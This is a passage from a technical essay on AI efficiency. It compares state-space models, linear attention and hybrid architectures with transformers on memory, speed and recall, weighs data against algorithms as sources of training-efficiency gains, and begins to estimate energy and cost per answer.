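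Mamba's speed depends on how it uses memory as well as on the scan. The state is N times as large as the input, and writing it to the GPU's main memory after every token would take longer than the arithmetic. Gu and Dao's program keeps the state in the small, fast memory on the chip, writes out only the results, and recalculates the intermediate states during training instead of storing them. It ran 20 to 40 times faster than a standard implementation of the scan. On sequences longer than about 2,000 tokens, it was also faster than FlashAttention-2, a highly optimized attention program.

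### State-space models as matrix multiplication

The scan has one serious weakness on a modern GPU. It multiplies numbers one by one, so it cannot use the tensor cores that supply most of the chip's speed. The same two researchers removed this weakness in Mamba-2. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, restricted A to a single number a_t, which multiplies the whole state. Writing out the recurrence then gives

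y_t = Σ_(s≤t) (a_t × … × a_(s+1)) (C_t·B_s) x_s

This looks much like attention, with C_t as the query, B_s as the key and x_s as the value, but it has no exponential, and the product of the factors a reduces the weight of older tokens. One large matrix multiplication computes C_t·B_s for all pairs of tokens, which suits tensor cores.

Linear attention arrives at nearly the same formula from the transformer side. Ordinary attention weights each value by exp(q·k). Without the exponential and the normalization, the sum can be regrouped:

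Σ_s (q_t·k_s) v_s = (Σ_s v_s k_sᵀ) q_t

The part in brackets no longer depends on the query, so the network can keep it as a running total, S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, and discard the individual keys and values. With the exponential in place, the network has to keep every key for later queries. Mamba-2 is linear attention with a decay factor in front of S_(t−1).

Computing all pairs takes work proportional to the square of the text's length, and the recurrence takes work proportional to the length but makes poor use of the chip. Mamba-2 combines the two by dividing the text into chunks. It uses the attention-like form inside each chunk and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. For a chunk of Q tokens, a state of N numbers per channel and a group of P channels, this takes about

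2Q(N + P) + 4NP

operations per token. If all three are equal, the total is 8N², however long the text is. Dao and Gu measured a speed 2 to 8 times that of Mamba's scan, and could also use a state 8 times as large with little slowdown. Their layer drew level with FlashAttention-2 at about 2,000 tokens and was six times faster at 16,000.

The restriction on A made the layer slightly less expressive. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) reports that Mamba-2 performs worse than the original Mamba when the two are equally efficient at inference. Mamba-2's designers accepted a weaker update so that tensor cores could run it, so the gain is hard to credit to the algorithm alone.

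### A worked example of memory

Take a transformer with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, each of which several query heads share. With 16-bit numbers, every token adds

2 (key and value) × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

to the KV cache, or 128 KiB. At 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel, the cache takes 16 GiB.

A state-space model of width 4,096, with twice as many channels as its width and 128 numbers per channel, has a state of 8,192 × 128 numbers per layer. (NVIDIA's Nemotron-H 8B has the same ratio of channels to width and the same 128 numbers per channel, according to *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026).) The state takes 2 MiB per layer, or 64 MiB for 32 layers. The transformer's cache reaches 64 MiB after 512 tokens and is 256 times as large at 131,072 tokens.

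The difference in size affects speed and energy because a transformer reads the whole cache for each token it generates. An H100, which reads 3.4 terabytes per second, needs about 5 milliseconds to read the 16 GiB cache and 0.02 milliseconds to read the 64 MiB state. At the 5 picojoules per bit that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu give for separate memory chips, reading the cache once takes about 0.7 joules, and reading the state once takes about 0.003 joules. A server can read the parameters once for many users, but it has to read a separate cache for each user's text.

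Cache size also limits how many texts fit on a chip at once. Gu and Dao found that Mamba generated 4 to 5 times as many tokens per second as a transformer of similar size, mainly because it had no cache and so could process more texts together. An untrained Mamba with 6.9 billion parameters generated tokens faster than a transformer with 1.3 billion.

State-space models also leave a chip's arithmetic circuits idle most of the time during generation. To generate a token, the chip performs about five operations on each two-byte entry of the state, or 2.5 operations per byte. An H100 can perform about 295 operations for each byte it reads, according to Lahoti and colleagues. One version of Mamba-3, called MIMO, uses this spare capacity. It writes four vectors into the state at each step instead of one, which raises the number of operations up to fourfold but barely changes the amount of data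 to move. One generation step of its recurrent layer took 0.179 milliseconds, compared with 0.203 for Mamba-2, and its predictions were better. The extra arithmetic improved efficiency, even though MIMO would look less efficient if measured by FLOP alone.

### A worked example of arithmetic

A transformer layer of width d performs 12d² + 2nd multiply-adds for a token with n tokens before it. Mamba removes only the second term. Each of its blocks has about 6d² parameters, and Gu and Dao use two blocks in place of one transformer layer, so the 12d² stays. Even if the recurrence itself were free, the saving could not exceed

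(12d² + 2nd) / 12d² = 1 + n/(6d)

For a model of width 4,096, this limit is 1.17 at 4,096 tokens and 6.3 at 131,072. In training, the average token has only half the text before it, which lowers the limits to 1.08 and 3.7. During generation, updating and reading the recurrence's 8,192 × 128 state takes about 1% as much arithmetic as the weight matrices.

Actual timings differ from these limits in both directions. Lahoti and colleagues compared Mamba-3 with a small Llama transformer running on vLLM, a widely used inference program. Reading a text and then generating one of the same length took both models about equally long at 512 tokens, but the transformer took 1.7 times as long as Mamba-3 at 4,096 tokens and 6.9 times as long at 16,384. At the transformer's width of 2,048, the arithmetic alone would explain a factor of about 2.3 at 16,384 tokens, and the rest presumably comes from reading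 the cache. When only reading the text, the transformer took three quarters of Mamba-3's time even at 16,384 tokens.

### Equal compute, nearly equal loss

Mamba's savings at long context would matter little if it predicted text less well than transformers. Gu and Dao trained Mamba models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the Pile, a large public text collection, and compared them with two kinds of transformer. Mamba beat the older GPT-3 design but only matched "Transformer++", which has the refinements that had become standard by 2023.

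The more famous result, that Mamba matches transformers twice its size, comes from a comparison with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text but built with an older recipe. Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on a set of common-sense and reading tests, while Pythia averaged 59.1% at the same size and 61.7% with 6.9 billion parameters. Mamba's lead in the scaling experiments disappeared when it was compared with Transformer++, so much of the gap with Pythia probably comes from refinements that transformers can use too.

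Lahoti and colleagues ran a more even comparison. They trained all models in the same way on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, in passages of about 2,000 tokens. These are the results for 1.5 billion parameters:

| Model | Perplexity | Average accuracy on language tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention | 10.45 | 55.8% |
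| Mamba-3 | 10.35 | 56.4% |
| Mamba-3, MIMO version | 10.24 | 57.6% |

DeepMind's 2022 scaling formula implies that a transformer of this size would need about 4% more training compute to match Mamba-2 and about 30% more to match the MIMO version. The formula is based on a different text collection, so these figures could be off by a good deal, but no plausible correction would raise them to a factor of ten. The recurrent part of the MIMO version also trains only about half as fast as that of the ordinary Mamba-3, which offsets some of its gain.

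These models are small. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM, the redesigned LSTM, reached a lower loss than transformers at every compute budget they tested. Beck also led the development of xLSTM, and a team usually tunes its own design better than the baseline. Even so, the result is evidence that models with a fixed-size state don't necessarily fall behind as they grow, as the older LSTM did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

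### Parity and the cost of a linear update

Mamba-2 cannot solve some tasks that a one-layer LSTM can, such as parity, which means deciding whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A network can solve parity by flipping a sign in its state each time it reads a one. Mamba-2 multiplies its state by a number between 0 and 1, which can shrink an entry but not change its sign. On sequences longer than those it was trained on, it did no better than guessing.

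Mamba-3 lets the update rotate pairs of entries as well as shrink them. The network can then track parity by rotating 180 degrees, which flips the sign, at each 1 in the input and not rotating at each 0. In Lahoti and colleagues' tests, it solved parity perfectly and scored 87.75% on arithmetic with brackets, compared with 0.88% for Mamba-2, on a scale where guessing scores about zero. The rotations add little computation because rotating B and C has the same effect, much as transformers already rotate queries and keys to encode position.

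### Limits on copying and recall

A better update rule cannot remove the limit that comes from the size of the state. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that any model with a fixed-size state fails to copy texts beyond a certain length. The reason is a matter of counting. A state of b bits can take 2^b different values, while a vocabulary of K tokens allows Kⁿ different texts of n tokens. If two texts leave the model in the same state, it continues in the same way after both, so at least one of the copies is wrong. Copying every possible text therefore requires

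b ≥ n × log₂ K

"Repeat After Me: Transformers are Better than State Space Models at Copying" proves that a two-layer transformer can copy texts whose length is exponential in the model's size. It can do this by finding where the last few tokens it wrote occur in the original and copying the token that follows them.

In practice, trained state-space models evidently fail long before they reach the counting limit. The 64 MiB state in the example above holds 537 million bits, enough for about 34 million random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. Yet Jelassi and colleagues found that trained transformers did much better than trained state-space models at copying and at retrieving information from a text.

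*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) studies such failures with phone books, in which a model has to find one entry among many. The phone book has 150 entries for an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model from NVIDIA and 400 for Mistral's Codestral Mamba, which makes fewer mistakes. A ten-digit number contains about 33 bits, so 150 of them contain about 5,000 bits, a tiny fraction of what a 64 MiB state could hold.

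The formula for linear attention suggests one cause. The state is a sum of values, each multiplied by its key. Looking up key k_j gives

S k_j = v_j (k_j·k_j) + Σ_(i≠j) v_i (k_i·k_j)

The first term is the value the model needs, and the sum is interference from everything else in the state. The interference vanishes only if the keys are perpendicular to one another, and an N-dimensional space holds at most N perpendicular keys. For random keys of length 1, the interference is about √(m/N) times as large as the value, where m is the number of other items. With N = 128 and 149 other items, it is slightly larger than the value. A real model does better because it has many heads and layers and can learn to space out its keys. But it still reaches the limit on how many separate items it can tell apart well before it runs out of bits.

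This also explains why Mamba can do very well on memory tests that require it to hold a single item for a long time, rather than the hundreds in a phone book. In one such test, Gu and Dao trained a two-layer network to recall which token had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. It learned the task on texts of 256 tokens and still solved it perfectly on texts of over a million.

Gated DeltaNet reduces the interference by correcting old entries instead of only adding new ones. Before it writes a value, it looks up what the state already returns for that key and subtracts the error:

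S_t = S_(t−1) − β (S_(t−1) k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ

Here β sets how much of the error to correct, and the full design shrinks S_(t−1) before making the correction. If the same key occurs twice, the new value replaces the old one, whereas plain linear attention would return the sum of both. This helps with outdated information, but the state can still hold only a limited number of different keys.

### Adding a few attention layers

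Most designers have dealt with the problem by keeping some attention. In a hybrid, most layers are recurrent, but every few layers one uses ordinary attention with a full KV cache. That layer can find an exact token anywhere in the text, and the residual connections carry what it finds to all later layers.

Lahoti and colleagues tested a hybrid with five Mamba-3 layers for each attention layer, again with 1.5 billion parameters:

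| Task | Transformer | Mamba-3 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from semi-structured text (SWDE) | 48.9% | 28.5% | 58.5% |
| Extracting facts from documents (FDA) | 58.4% | 23.4% | 65.9% |
| Answering questions (TQA) | 67.5% | 64.5% | 64.8% |

On the two extraction tasks, pure Mamba-3 scored about half as high as the transformer, and the hybrid outscored both. Lahoti and colleagues note that an earlier NVIDIA study, *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), also found that hybrids outperform transformers.

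Combining Mamba-3 with attention can weaken its retrieval from texts longer than those in training. In the easiest test, with texts twice the training length, pure Mamba-3 still found a hidden item 88% of the time, while the hybrid's rate fell to 36% and the transformer's to zero. An extra normalization step raised the hybrid's rate to 100% but lowered its score on documents from 65.9% to 52.4%. Lahoti and colleagues call the behaviour of hybrids complex and often unintuitive, and do not determine where the normalization should go.

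The largest like-for-like comparison comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid and a full-attention model with the same recipe. The hybrid has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. Its recurrent layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a version of Gated DeltaNet with finer control over what to forget. The full-attention model uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the stored keys and values, so its cache was already small. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, *Kimi Linear* reports scores of 51.0 for the hybrid, 47.9 for a similar hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, and 47.2 for full attention.

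The hybrid cut the KV cache by up to 75%. As in the worked examples, its speed advantage grew with the length of the text. According to the *Kimi Linear* project page, the two models were about equally fast at 4,000 tokens, but the hybrid was 4 times as fast at 128,000 tokens and 6.3 times as fast at a million. A cache a quarter as large takes a quarter as long to read, and the gain beyond fourfold probably comes from fitting more texts on the chip at once.

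*Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) estimates how many tokens back each channel of Kimi Linear's recurrent layers can reach. The median is about one token, 95% of channels reach no more than about 180, and only 0.6% reach beyond 8,000. Most of the recurrent memory therefore seems to handle nearby tokens, while the attention layers probably do much of the long-distance retrieval.

Keeping attention in some layers also keeps some of its computational demands. The next table extends the worked examples to a hybrid with attention in one layer out of four. The operation counts are averages per layer for the last token of the text, and leave out the small number of operations used by the recurrence.

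| Design | Memory, 4,096 tokens | Memory, 131,072 tokens | Multiply-adds, 4,096 tokens | Multiply-adds, 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in all 32 layers | 512 MiB | 16 GiB | 235 million | 1,275 million |
| Attention in 8 layers | 176 MiB | 4.05 GiB | 210 million | 470 million |
| No attention | 64 MiB | 64 MiB | 201 million | 201 million |

At the longer length, the hybrid reduces memory by a factor of 4 and arithmetic by a factor of 2.7, whereas a pure state-space model would reduce them by factors of 256 and 6.3. Neither reduction can exceed a factor of 4 in this hybrid, however long the text, because a quarter of its layers still use attention.

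### Hybrids in the leading open models

By late 2026, the best open model was a hybrid. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of a million tokens. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, with three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of full attention. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, released in October, is K3 with further post-training. K3.1 Pro scored above recent models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta on a widely used index of benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December it was 93 days behind the best closed models, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

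Lahoti and colleagues also cite large hybrids from NVIDIA, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team, and write that these match pure transformers at much higher efficiency. NVIDIA removed more attention than Moonshot did. Of the 52 blocks in its Nemotron-H 8B, 24 are Mamba-2, 24 are feed-forward and only 4 are attention.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, built hybrids with linear attention but then returned to full attention. K3's success shows that a hybrid can come within months of the frontier, but not that a transformer trained with the same resources would have done worse. The matched comparison in Kimi Linear is better evidence on that question, although its models were nearly sixty times smaller than K3.

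### A smaller jump than the transformer

The move from transformers to state-space models improved training efficiency far less than the move from LSTMs to transformers did. At the scale of 2017, transformers were probably tens of times more efficient to train than recurrent networks. In Lahoti and colleagues' comparison, at equal compute and short context, the best state-space model matches a transformer trained with perhaps 1.3 times the compute, and Mamba-2 offers almost no gain.

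Moonshot reports on its Kimi blog that Kimi K3 improves scaling efficiency about 2.5-fold over Kimi K2, but K3's hybrid layers can account for only part of that gain. 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, a Chinese news page that carries Moonshot's own statement, defines the figure as 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute when training is compute-optimal. It covers every change between the two models, including a sparser mixture of experts that selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, new connections between layers, and better training and data recipes. K2 came out in July 2025, a year before K3, so the total gain is about as large as the 2.7-fold annual gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language models in general.

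The gain in generating text grows with context length, from close to nothing for a short question to about sixfold for Kimi Linear at a million tokens. Sixfold is about two and a half of the ten doublings in a 1000-fold target, and it applies only to work on very long texts. Such work is becoming more common, because models that reason at length or act as agents produce and reread large amounts of text.

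In their chapter on algorithms, Chen and colleagues present state-space models as the next in a series of jumps, which overstates how much these models have helped with training. Elsewhere, they list state-space models among the methods to combine with attention in compact, energy-efficient models, which is close to how developers use them now. Larger savings at long context would require either fewer attention layers, which risks losing recall, or attention that reads only part of its cache.

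## The share of better data and training recipes

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolated a larger efficiency gain than Gundlach and colleagues traced to particular methods. Better training text could explain part of the difference.

### How better text saves compute

Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6PD operations, whether the text is advertising or a chemistry textbook. If the model learns m times as much from each token, it can reach the same loss with the same number of parameters and only D/m tokens, so training takes 6PD/m operations. Text from which the model learns three times as much per token therefore gives a compute-equivalent gain of 3.

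The simplest way to improve training text is to filter it. OpenWebText, the public counterpart of GPT-2's training text, contains about 9 billion tokens, all from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, starts from scrapes of the whole web and keeps the pages that a trained classifier predicts will improve a language model's performance.

Developers also choose how much training text to take from each kind of source. DeepMind took 27% of the training text for Gopher, a 2021 model, from 2.1 terabytes of books. The Pile, a public collection, has about a twentieth as much book text. Training on more books exposes a model to more long, edited passages for the same compute.

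A third option is to have a language model write new text or rephrase existing text. The developers of Kimi K2 rephrased passages on general knowledge and mathematics, which worked better than repeating the original passages in training. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, also falls into this category.

Synthetic text takes compute to produce, which a count of training compute leaves out. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. If a model with 10P parameters wrote all D training tokens for a model with P parameters, the writing would take about 20PD FLOP, over three times the roughly 6PD used in training. Synthetic text therefore saves compute overall only if developers reuse it for many models, or if the new model answers enough questions to offset the compute used to generate it.

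### Why data count as algorithms

Most studies of algorithmic progress estimate how much of an improvement comes from compute and attribute the rest to better methods. Replacing a poor collection of text with a good one of equal size changes neither P nor D, so these studies count any benefit as better methods.

The measured benefit of better training data depends on the test. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better training text does little to improve prediction of a fixed body of ordinary text, the performance measure used by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Their tests may therefore have picked up few improvements in data. Scores on knowledge or mathematics benchmarks improve much more when models are trained on text that teaches those subjects.

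Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues from experience that most of what people call algorithmic progress is data progress. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Millidge compares this to preparing a child for one exam from birth, and suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008. Spending on data also supports his view, since Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI developers.

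One reply is that large gains also appear without distilled or synthetic data. A commenter on Byrnes's essay compared DeepMind's Gopher with two other model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. None of the three used distillation, paid data contractors or text chosen to resemble the benchmarks. Yet Gopher matched the others' scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage, with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answers that Gopher learned from about 20 times as much book text and far more news. The comparison rules out distillation as the cause of this tenfold gain, but it cannot separate the effect of DeepMind's training methods from that of its choice of sources. Gopher was also the oldest of the three, so the gain is hard to describe as progress over time.

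Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Another commenter would count synthetic data as an algorithmic improvement, because better algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned entirely from games against itself, and few people would credit its success to better data. Filtering raises the same problem, since the classifier that selects the pages is an algorithm.

### Patel and Han's experiment

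Millidge suggested settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new text, with compute held fixed. In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for an open model and one public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. A recipe covers the architecture, optimizer, initial parameter values, learning-rate schedule and similar settings.

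They trained new models on combinations of the two, with five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes, training the smaller models on more text, and used the loss on unseen text from the same collection to find the best balance between model size and amount of text. All models used GPT-2's tokenizer and processed passages of up to 2,048 tokens.

Loss is a poor basis for comparing models trained on different datasets, because each model has an advantage on text like its training data. Patel and Han therefore scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They found the smallest compute budget at which a newer recipe or dataset matched the score of a reference model trained with a given budget. The gain is the ratio of the two budgets. The table gives their results at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The total for recipes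 and data together is the yearly rate compounded over six years.

| What changed, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45–1.57× |
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19–1.29× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

Data thus saved 3.2 times as much compute as model recipes did. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44, but the joint gain is only about 15. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because a statistical model that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even if the effects on scores add up, the compute savings need not multiply. With both improvements, a model matches the 2019 baseline at about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and each improvement may save less at such a small budget.

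Because of this overlap, data's share depends on the order of the changes. If both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, adding the new data first gives a factor of 12, and the new recipe then gives a further factor of only 1.25. In the opposite order, the recipe gives 3.7 and the data a further factor of about 4. On a logarithmic scale, data account for 92% of the total gain when they come first and 52% when they come second, or 72% on average. Data contribute more in either order, but their lead is much less certain than it appears from comparing 12.0 with 3.7.

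Some individual results were odd. Models trained on the Pile did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the Pile's patents, legal opinions and scientific papers help little with everyday English questions. The 2022 NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, although its models predicted text better. Patel and Han carefully tuned only the learning rate, and in the full grid they trained just one model for each combination of recipe and collection. They expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars.

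Patel and Han's most important caveat is that a compute-equivalent gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP does not measure what they think was the main contribution of model research, making larger amounts of compute usable. Larger models and longer training runs fail in ways that small ones do not: gradients grow out of control, memory runs out, or the chips spend too long exchanging data. Many of the best-known changes since 2019 prevent such failures, including better placement of the steps that rescale a network's numbers, mixture of experts, and the FlashAttention program. Small models gain little from these changes. OLMo-2's extra rescaling steps, for example, may help only at larger scale.

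Data quality may also matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. In a small network, junk in the training text crowds out something useful. Strict filtering can even hurt large models by leaving too little text. Developers train leading models on up to 100 times as much text as would be optimal for training alone, because this keeps the models smaller and cheaper to run. With a strictly filtered collection, they would have to repeat the same text dozens of times.

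Other omissions could shift the shares in either direction. Patel and Han did not test proprietary text, expert answers or synthetic data, any of which could raise data's share. They also fixed the tokenizer and left out changes that only make inference more efficient. Including these could raise model design's share. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison excludes the switch from LSTMs. Patel and Han's joint rate of 1.57 a year is also well below the 2.7 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for a longer period and larger models.

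The result still weakens Chen and colleagues' argument that past changes in architecture show a need for research into which computation is necessary. At the scale Patel and Han tested, most of the gain since 2019 came from choosing better text, which did not change the computation per token. Most of the newer datasets are selected from the same web scrape, Common Crawl, so this source of progress is finite unless synthetic or newly collected text can extend it.

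### GPT-2's level for $73

A larger example includes hardware gains as well. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a small open program for training a language model from scratch. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that training GPT-2 in 2019 took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors, which cost about $43,000 at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, a model trained with nanochat beat GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

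Byrnes offers a rough guess at where the 600 came from:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (optimization) × 8 (data)

The factor of 6 comes from Epoch AI's estimate that operations per dollar rose 30% a year. "Optimization" here means programming that uses the chips better. The factor of 8 reflects the difference between pages shared on Reddit and FineWeb-Edu, a large collection selected for its educational value. Byrnes has no experience in training language models and checked only that the factors were plausible. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about a third of the total gain and 45% of the gain excluding hardware.

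Published figures allow a partial check. Training cost depends on the number of operations, the price of the hardware relative to its peak speed, and the share of that speed the run uses. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and Karpathy believes it processed 100 billion tokens, which would make 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The nanochat run took 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach gives a peak speed of 420 trillion operations per second for the Google unit that cost $8 an hour. An H100 reaches 989 trillion at 16-bit precision and cost about $3 an hour in Karpathy's example.

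| | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 9 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 21× |
| Peak operations per dollar | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3× |
| Utilization | 11% | 50% | 4.5× |
| Cost | $43,000 | $73 | 590× |

The hardware factor agrees with Byrnes's. Byrnes guessed that the number of operations fell 40-fold (5 × 8) and utilization rose 2.5-fold, whereas the table shows a smaller fall and a larger rise. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passes GPT-2's training made through its text. The table assumes about 10, and other estimates range from 12 to 100. With 20 passes, operations would have fallen 42-fold and utilization risen only 2.3-fold, almost exactly as Byrnes guessed.

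Gundlach rejects 20 passes because, in a similar calculation, they would imply that utilization had fallen. That calculation puts the hardware gain at 11-fold because it uses the H100's advertised speed, which assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, the gain is about 5.5-fold, and 20 passes are no longer implausible.

The saving in operations is harder to divide between data and the learning algorithm. Gundlach uses Karpathy's earlier reproductions of GPT-2 on FineWeb-Edu. The largest version matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, a gain of three- or fourfold. The smallest needed fewer than 10 billion, a tenfold gain. These gains reflect both better text and better use of it, since OpenAI repeated a small collection many times and Karpathy mostly used fresh text. Gundlach suggests a factor of 2 to 4 for quality alone, at a fixed amount of text,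 and on this evidence doubts that most progress comes from data. Specialized tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, may be an exception because text on the right subject matters more for them.

The later history of nanochat includes one fairly direct measurement of the effect of better data. In March 2026, its contributors switched the training text to ClimbMix, a collection from NVIDIA, and the time to reach GPT-2's score fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a 1.37-fold speedup. The two preceding improvements, which included a move to 8-bit arithmetic, gave a combined speedup of 1.10-fold.

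### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun keeps the training data fixed, so contestants would make little headway if nearly all progress came from data. They use eight H100s to train a model with about 124 million active parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on a fixed sample of FineWeb falls to 3.28. They can change the architecture, optimizer and code.

Karpathy's 2024 program, the starting point, took 45 minutes. By January 2025 the record was about 3 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. By then the record was 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Gundlach estimates that nearly all of this speedup came from doing fewer operations, and a factor of about 1.1 from running them faster.

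METR attributes much of the speedup to known techniques. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries contributed a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0-fold, and inventions 1.6-fold. The best-known invention is Muon, an optimizer that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used to train far larger models.

The speedrun's 31-fold gain in 22 months works out to more than sixfold a year, but Gundlach treats it as a stand-in for progress on GPT-2-style models from 2019 to 2026 and spreads it over those seven years, which gives a factor of 1.61 a year. METR's history of the records gives some support for using the longer period, since the first 20 records mostly came from catching up with published research. Including a rough tenfold gain from data and how it is used would raise the total to about 300-fold, or a factor of 2.2 a year.

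The rate of 1.61 a year with fixed data is well above the 1.24 that Patel and Han found for model recipes. Over six years, it compounds to about 17-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for theirs. The two results are compatible if the yearly recipes missed much of what was possible at small scale. OLMo-2's developers wanted a design that would train reliably at large scale, while speedrunners tune every setting for one model, one text collection and one loss. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said that some of the tricks probably won't work on larger models. A fair estimate for ordinary practice would therefore be below 1.61 a year, but the speedrun shows that better methods can save a lot of compute without better data.

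The latest record, set by Herman Brunborg in October 2026, departs from the fixed-data condition. The run took 6.7 seconds, down from 39.9, and was about 400 times as fast as the first entry. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) explains the method. Processors that earlier entries had left mostly idle build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

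The table covers far more text than the network trains on, including passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that the network has most likely never seen. Hints reduced the loss on such passages from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19, although Brunborg attributes most of the overall gain to common phrases. So part of the sixfold speedup comes from access to more text, and the records up to March 2026 are better evidence of how much algorithms can save when the data stay fixed.

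## Cost and energy per answer

Developers train a model once but may run it billions of times, so the energy that AI uses depends heavily on how much each answer takes. Companies rarely publish the energy or the number of operations used per answer. They do publish the prices of their models, but prices also depend on competition and profit margins.

### What an answer takes

To generate a token, a chip reads the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory. It then performs about two operations for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the network uses for that token. A server usually handles a batch of B users at once and generates one token for each of them per step. The step takes roughly the longer of two times:

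memory time = (parameter bytes + B × cache bytes) / memory speed

arithmetic time = 2 × active parameters × B / arithmetic speed

The energy per token is the chip's power times the length of the step, divided by B.

A model with 10 billion 16-bit parameters fills 20 gigabytes. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, reads 3.4 terabytes per second and draws 1,000 watts would take 5.9 milliseconds to read the parameters and 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. With a single user, the chip would therefore spend nearly all its time reading memory, and each token would take about 6 joules. With 64 users, each with a text of 4,096 tokens and a cache of 512 MiB, the chip would still read the parameters only once per step, but it would also have to read 64 caches. A step would take 16 milliseconds, and each token would take about 0.25 joules, 24 times less than with one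 user. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured a somewhat smaller gain of 11 to 20 times for the same batch size.

Each question token takes less energy than an answer token because the chip can process all the question tokens together, using each parameter many times after reading it. At 40% utilization, a question token takes about 0.05 joules. A 500-token answer to a 4,000-token question would therefore take about 325 joules, or 0.09 watt-hours, excluding cooling and the rest of the server.

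Developers can reduce this figure with fewer active parameters, shorter answers, smaller caches or larger batches. Combining these methods doesn't always yield the full savings of each. A mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic per token, but different users' tokens use different experts, so with a large batch the chip still has to read most of the parameters.

### Working backwards from prices

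In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used prices to estimate how much of the improvement came from something other than hardware. They combined the cheapest provider's token prices for each model, from April 2024 to November 2025, with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens the model used on a benchmark to calculate the price of running the whole test. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. Their third benchmark was a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

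For each benchmark they fitted the equation

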